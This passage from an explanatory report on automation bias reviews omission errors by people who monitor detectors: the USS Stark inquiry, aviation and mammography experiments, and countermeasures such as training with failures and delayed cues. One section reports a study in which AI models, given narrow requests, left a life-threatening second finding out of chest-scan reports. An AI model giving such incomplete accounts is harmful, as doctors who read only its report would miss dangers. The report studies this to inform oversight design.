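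The inquiry's findings (U.S. Navy, 2018) do not support this reading. Radar operators tracked the aircraft continuously from about 21:01. At 21:03 an operator asked for permission to radio the pilot a warning and was told "No, wait". At about 21:05 the aircraft turned towards the ship from 32.5 nautical miles away, and nobody in the combat information centre noticed. The officer in charge there, who had assumed that the aircraft would fly past, saw the turn on the radar at about 21:07, the same minute the aircraft fired its first missile.

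The crew was working without the radar's automatic detection and tracking equipment, which was out of commission. An operator was watching the information on the screen, but nobody realized in time what it meant. The crew's situation was closer to that of the people in Duley's experiment who missed the failures even with the gauges in front of them.

The Stark had equipment that could have warned of a missile. According to a U.S. Naval Institute article that compares the Navy's inquiry with a congressional committee's, the main operator of the ship's electronic-warfare receiver had switched off its audible missile alarm. The operator later said it went off too easily and distracted from other work. Neither of the two operators saw a missile warning on the screen, and it remains unclear whether the receiver detected the missiles at all. The software that identified Exocets may have been out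 of date.

Switching off an alarm because it sounds too often is what we would expect from people who have stopped complying with a detector prone to false alarms, and it is not evidence that anyone took the receiver's silence to mean safety. The released copy of the Navy's report has the investigators' opinions blacked out, but the Institute quotes two, which blame the captain's lack of "combat-oriented leadership" and a watch team whose readiness "had disintegrated".

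Other well-known military cases do not fit either. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, use the US Army's Patriot missile system as an example of people following a machine's wrong directions, and the Navy's Aegis system as an example of people rejecting correct ones. Their example of an omission error is the first fatal US crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, when the software failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky while the driver watched a film. The grounding of the Royal Majesty, a civilian ship, is a much better documented example than any of the military ones.

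Confirmed military cases may be scarce partly because a target nobody saw seldom leads to an inquiry. Investigators arrive when something explodes or runs aground. If a filter leaves out a launcher and it drives away unseen, there is no wreck and perhaps no record. People also tend to judge harmful inaction less severely than harmful action. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore weak evidence that such errors are rare.

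### AI models that leave out what nobody asked about

Systems that write reports can filter data without deleting any, because a person who reads only a model's summary of an image can learn only what the summary includes. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, tested how much such a summary leaves out when the request is narrow.

Shin wrote 64 short descriptions of chest scans, each containing a lung nodule and a second, life-threatening finding, such as air trapped in the chest and squeezing the lung. Four AI models read each description under three instructions. When asked to report everything clinically significant, they mentioned the dangerous finding almost every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned it in 8 per cent of cases, GPT-4o mini in 9 per cent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48 per cent and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53 per cent.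 When told to report only the nodule, none of them mentioned the dangerous finding.

Each model had reported the same finding in the same text when asked an open question, so the omissions can't be due to an inability to recognise the danger. The models also did the assigned task. GPT-4o completed the nodule work-up in 88 per cent of cases but left out the dangerous finding in 80 per cent. An evaluation that scored only the nodule work-up would have rated it highly.

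One could object that a model told to discuss the nodule is just following instructions. Shin replies that people miss things in the same way, because the task narrows their attention. This reply works for an ordinary request to discuss the nodule, since a doctor asked for a nodule work-up would still be expected to mention a collapsing lung. It is much less persuasive when the model is told to mention nothing else, because the model was then told to leave things out.

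The result varied a good deal between models, and more capable models did not reliably leave out less. In 24 of the scenarios, under the narrow instructions, Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned the second finding 83 to 96 per cent of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro at most 9 per cent. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but many of its answers were empty, which left only nine usable comparisons for the work-up request.

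Shin also found the effect in images. Four models counted the ribs in chest images on which Shin had placed a star or a faint disc. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini never mentioned the star while counting, although they usually did when asked to describe everything. In 36 driving scenarios the effect was weaker, probably because the hazards were more obvious.

The wording of the request raised the models' miss rate for the second finding from about zero to between 47 and 92 per cent. For a doctor who read only the report, the recovery rate in the formula would be zero, so the loss rate would equal the miss rate. Shin measured the miss rates, but the evidence is limited. The scenarios were built from templates, other language models judged the answers, and two of the 12 source images for the visual test turned out not to be X-rays. The zero recovery rate assumes that doctors would read only the report,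 which Shin did not test.

The result is harder to apply to military imagery. A conventional detector is trained to find a fixed list of objects, and no instruction will make it report anything else, so it has no equivalent of the open request. A language model that summarises surveillance for an analyst who has asked about tanks is a closer match. Shin's results give a reason to test whether such a summary would leave out a missile launcher beside the tanks, but they don't show that it would.

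Shin also tried giving a second model each narrow report and the original description of the scan, and asking what the report had left out. In 24 scenarios where GPT-4o mini had not mentioned the dangerous finding, the second model caught every omission. In 24 other scenarios with no second finding, it raised three false alerts, or one in eight. At that rate, a system that wrote 10,000 reports a day would produce about 1,250 false alerts daily. The second model could catch the omissions only because it had the original description. With the report alone, it would have had no more chance of finding them than the doctor.

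## Which countermeasures reduce omission errors

People, like Shin's second model, can catch what a detector missed only if they can see the original data. Accountability, training and better displays can raise the recovery rate by leading people to check more of the unflagged data or notice more of what is in it. They can't raise it when a filter hides the unflagged data.

Even when all the data was visible, several popular measures reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that the usual responses to over-reliance, training and changes of procedure, do not address all of its causes. The experiments mostly support this, although one form of training did reduce omission errors.

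### Answering for the result

In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported an experiment in which 181 participants worked with an imperfect aid. Participants who expected to be held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission errors, but those who expected to be held accountable for their speed or tracking did not.

The difference between these groups suggests that accountability moves people's attention towards whatever they think others will judge. If it simply made people try harder, all of the groups should have improved. Someone who has to justify their steering has a reason to watch the steering display, but they pay no more attention to the gauges than before.

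The benefit of accountability may not extend to professionals. Mosier and colleagues found that making airline pilots accountable did not improve their performance, perhaps because pilots are already accountable for every flight.

Accountability did help in a task closer to target detection. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a simulated combat search by 52 students, whose aid was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but not if they were held accountable. Identification errors can include attacking one's own side as well as overlooking an enemy, so the result does not show how many omission errors accountability prevented.

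An experimenter knows about every event and so can see every miss. An analyst's supervisor sees false reports and slow work but seldom learns of a missed launcher, so the analyst is held accountable mainly for speed. Accountability for speed did not reduce omission errors in the 2000 experiment. To hold analysts accountable for missed targets, someone would have to search some of the unflagged images independently.

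### A second person on watch

Skitka tested whether a second person would catch what the first one missed. In the experiment, 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. They did the same simulated flying task as in the original student experiment, with an aid that failed to announce six events. In each pair, one student steered and pressed the buttons. The other watched the same screen and did multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. The experimenters told both that they were responsible for monitoring.

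Students missed 1.85 of the six events on average, and the pairs did not do significantly better than the students working alone. If each member of a pair had independently missed 31 per cent of the events, both would have missed the same event only about one time in ten, and the pairs would have missed about 0.6 of the six. An experiment with 48 crews of each kind would almost certainly have detected a gap that large, though it could have failed to detect an improvement of half an event.

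The two students therefore seem to have lapsed at the same time. Both had other work, and both had the same aid to tell them when to look. Each could also have relied on the other to watch the gauges. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

In a companion study at NASA, the bias also persisted in two-person crews of professional pilots. This shows that a second pilot does not remove the problem, but the study had no pilots working alone, so it can't show whether a second pilot reduces it. Skitka et al. (2000) report the student experiment in *Automation bias and errors*, where teams and individuals were equally likely to miss events the aid had not announced.

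These results don't rule out a better arrangement, in which the second person has no other task and searches the raw data without seeing the aid's output. That person's misses would be less correlated with the first person's, but the organisation would have to pay for a full second search.

### A warning or a failure in training

The crew experiment also compared three kinds of instruction. One group heard that they could check the aid's messages against the gauges and the map, and another heard that they had to. A third group learned that people tend to over-rely on such aids, what omission and commission errors are, and how to avoid both. Half the participants also saw the word "Verify" with every message.

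None of these measures reduced omission errors. The lesson about over-reliance did reduce commission errors, to 2.59 out of six, compared with 3.84 for the group told that they could check and 3.31 for the group told that they must. The word "Verify" had no effect on either kind of error.

The aid's messages may explain the difference. A message can remind people of the lesson and prompt them to look at the gauge, but they get no such reminder when the aid is silent. The word "Verify" had the same limitation, since it could appear only with a message.

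Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tried letting the aid fail during training. They had 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded, supervise a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. When a fault occurred, the aid normally raised an alarm, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. To check the aid, the students had to click to see most of the readings they needed, and each reading disappeared after ten seconds, so the computer could record their checks.

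All the students were told that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. During an hour of practice with ten faults, the aid missed two for one group and none for the other. The students recorded the faults they found, and the experimenter told them every 20 minutes how well they had done. In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid caught the first nine faults, missed the tenth, caught the next two, missed the thirteenth and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

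| | Warning only | Warning and two misses in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while the aid was silent | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Students who missed the first unannounced fault | 80% | 18% |
| Students who missed the second unannounced fault | 22% | 18% |

This is the largest reduction in omission errors of any of these measures, but it comes from very few people. The percentages for the first fault match eight students out of ten and two out of 11, so the comparison seems to leave out one or two students from the group that got only a warning. Students who caught that fault had not checked significantly more than those who missed it, so the practice may have worked partly by teaching students what a fault looks like when there is no alarm.

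The benefit lasted through nine faults that the aid handled correctly. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people overseeing AI agents lost some of their extra care after an agent completed just one task correctly. The feedback in training may explain the difference, but the two tasks also differ in most other ways.

The group that got only a warning had caught up by the second unannounced fault. Experiencing one failure in the test had apparently taught them what the others learned in practice. In this simulation an untreated fault got worse until readings left their safe range, so students who missed it had a good chance of finding out. Image analysts, like the people in the gauge experiments, seldom find out what they have missed, so they would need to train on cases the detector misses, with feedback.

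Practice with misses did not reduce commission errors. About three-quarters of the students followed the wrong diagnosis at the fourteenth fault, split almost evenly between the two groups. In an earlier experiment by Bahner and colleagues, the aid gave wrong diagnoses during practice. Participants later checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not check more while the aid was silent. Trainees therefore seem to need to experience each kind of failure, and wrong boxes in training would not prepare an analyst for missing ones.

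### What the West Point comparison measured

Some evidence suggests that a broader military education helps people use AI advice well. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues invited 529 West Point cadets to an experiment, and 236 completed it. In each of ten trials, a cadet had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most trials the cadet then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change the answer. The comparison group was 702 people from nine countries, aged 25 or under and with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

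On the easier trials with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation 3.9 per cent of the time, and the public 9.0 per cent. These shares include trials in which the advice was correct. The estimates for trials with wrong advice only, adjusted for differences such as age, sex and practice scores, are 8 per cent for the cadets and 18 per cent for the public.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and the public in 45.1 per cent. These figures look far too high. The advice was correct in about half the trials, so the cadets would have had to reject correct advice nearly nine times in ten, yet they identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly without help. Most of these "rejections" were probably trials in which the person's first answer already matched the advice, so there was nothing to change.

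The gap in following wrong advice is more credible, but training may not be its cause, as Kahn and colleagues accept. The public's practice score was 52 per cent, about what guessing would give, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The adjustment for practice scores should account for some of this. The three years between the surveys, and whatever leads people to choose a military academy, could also contribute to the gap.

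The experiment measured deference to advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they could not assess omission errors, because people who received no advice could not revise their answers. Their result gives little reason to expect that cadets would search an unmarked image more thoroughly than anyone else.

### Confidence figures and explanations

An aid can also show how far to trust it at a given moment. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested this with 30 instructor pilots, who each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. A neural network helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half the pilots knew only the system's overall reliability, and the other half saw its confidence continually updated. The pilots with updates had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their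 first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the system's accuracy more precisely.

This is good evidence, from experienced pilots, that confidence information helps people handle a system's output. It is weaker evidence about omission errors, because reversing a response means correcting an action already taken. In Bartlett and McCarley's experiment with coloured dots, showing a figure for the strength of the aid's evidence made no difference, so the benefit may depend on the task.

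To reduce omission errors, a display would have to show how far people can trust the detector when it flags nothing. For instance, it could show a warning that the detector works badly in snow. The closest test is Bagheri and Jamieson's follow-up study, in which people who knew how the automation's reliability depended on context caught more of its failures. A display could also faintly mark objects that scored just below the threshold. This would help people notice those objects, but not a launcher whose new canopy gave it a score close to zero.

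Explanations of an aid's choice have a similar limitation. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* (Patton, Wickens and colleagues, 2023), 126 people recruited online steered a ship on a simplified radar screen and tried to work out which of six other ships was hunting or shadowing them. An aid highlighted the most likely ship. Half the participants also saw a sentence giving the reason, such as how many of the last 15 moves the ship had spent shadowing theirs.

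The aid raised accuracy by about 25 percentage points to 75 per cent, though the aid alone was right 87 per cent of the time. The explanations did not improve accuracy further, but they raised trust from 5.0 to 5.5 on a seven-point scale. When the aid highlighted the wrong ship, people followed it 74 per cent of the time with an explanation and 68 per cent without, a difference that could easily be chance. People did seem to read the explanations, since they paused for longer when the sentence first appeared.

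The aid in this experiment always highlighted a ship, so participants never had to respond to an aid that flagged nothing. But a wrong highlight did make them miss the hostile ship, much as a wrong box can make people miss a vehicle elsewhere in an image. The sentence described only the highlighted ship and gave people no reason to watch the other five. Patton and colleagues suggest that people may also have been too busy tracking the ships' movements to use the sentence.

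A message that reports the absence of a target may be worse than no message, because it gives people something to defer to. *The message matters* examined aids that put a message beside a mammogram instead of marking the image. People still relied on the aid too much, but they missed fewer cancers when the message was definite and appeared only to warn of a possible cancer, instead of appearing on every image.

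### Looking first and seeing the cues afterwards

Another way to protect the search is to show the cues only after the person has searched the image without help. The person then checks any marked spots they overlooked. Because the search is already finished, the cues can't draw the eyes away from a target, and a missing cue can't cut the search short. In the hypothetical example of 100 vehicles, this would keep the recovery rate at 70 per cent, and the analyst would find 90 vehicles instead of 84. However, the analyst has to search every image in full and then spend time checking the marks.

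The US Food and Drug Administration requires radiologists to view an image unaided before they use computer-aided detection. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* explains why earlier experiments had not settled whether this is the best order. Drew and colleagues had tested two ways of showing the cues, but compared each only with no cues, not with each other. Hupse and colleagues had compared the two directly, but cancers were common in their test and readers saw some of the mammograms more than once. Du-Crow and colleagues had suggested that viewing the image unaided first might have a drawback.

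In the new experiments, which used rare targets, people who searched before seeing the cues missed fewer targets than people who saw the cues from the start, and they made no more false alarms. This result is the best support for delaying cues, but it combines trials with correct and incorrect cues, so it is not a recovery rate.

Giving people control over the cues worked less well. When participants could decide whether to see the cues, they chose to see them on only 34 per cent of trials. Rare use limits both the harm and the good that optional cues can do.

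It also isn't enough to instruct readers to search before they look at the software's marks. The film readers in the British mammography study were told to do this and still found fewer of the unmarked cancers than readers without the software. They may not have followed the instruction, or they may have searched less carefully because they knew a second opinion was coming. Software can enforce the order by withholding its marks until the reader has entered an answer, but it can't make the reader search properly, and readers under time pressure may only glance at the film first.

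### Artificial targets on the sonar display

Sonar operators watch for rare signals that are weak or brief, and they usually don't learn whether they have missed one. In *Countering loss of vigilance in sonar watchstanding*, Mackie, Wylie and Smith (1994) addressed both problems by adding artificial signals to the display and telling people how well they had done.

In four experiments, people detected targets markedly faster with this treatment, and the advantage generally grew the longer they were on watch. They spent more time looking at the search display and got better at telling signals from noise. They also needed less evidence to report a signal, so false alarms rose modestly, though people quickly recognised most of these as mistakes. The benefit did not come simply from having more signals to find. A fifth experiment confirmed the benefit with trained operators and prototype displays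 of an advanced sonar system.

These experiments measured vigilance in general, not the effect of an aid flagging nothing. But the method directly addresses the reasons people stop checking an aid. Artificial targets make each check more likely to find something, and people learn from the feedback about misses they would otherwise not know about.

To use the method with a detector, trainers would have to leave the artificial targets unmarked. If the detector cued them all, operators would only practise responding to cues. Unmarked artificial targets would also let the organisation keep measuring the recovery rate, which it can't do with real targets that nobody found. The accuracy of that measure would depend on how realistic the artificial targets were, since operators might learn to spot them without getting better at finding real ones.

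### When the unflagged data are hidden

When a detector filters the data an analyst receives, looking at the data before seeing any cues doesn't help the analyst find what the detector missed, because those items were never passed on. Training the analyst on examples of the detector's misses has the same problem. Accountability could help only if it applied to whoever chose the detector's threshold.

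Engineers can estimate a detector's hit rate by adding artificial targets to the data before the detector runs. If they insert 50 launchers into incoming video and the detector flags 30, its hit rate on such launchers is about 60 per cent, with a plausible range of roughly 46 to 74 per cent. The test does not find the real targets that the detector missed, but it helps a commander judge how far to trust an empty screen. It works only for the kinds of target that engineers think to insert.

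Checking a random sample of the hidden data could reveal kinds of target that nobody had thought of, but it takes a lot of time when targets are rare. In the invented example with 10,000 hours of video, the detector missed 100 events in 9,600 unflagged hours. Someone who watched 96 of those hours would come across one event on average and use nearly all of the team's 100 hours. Sampling where the detector is likely to be weak, such as video shot in snow, should find more misses per hour, if the organisation kept the video.
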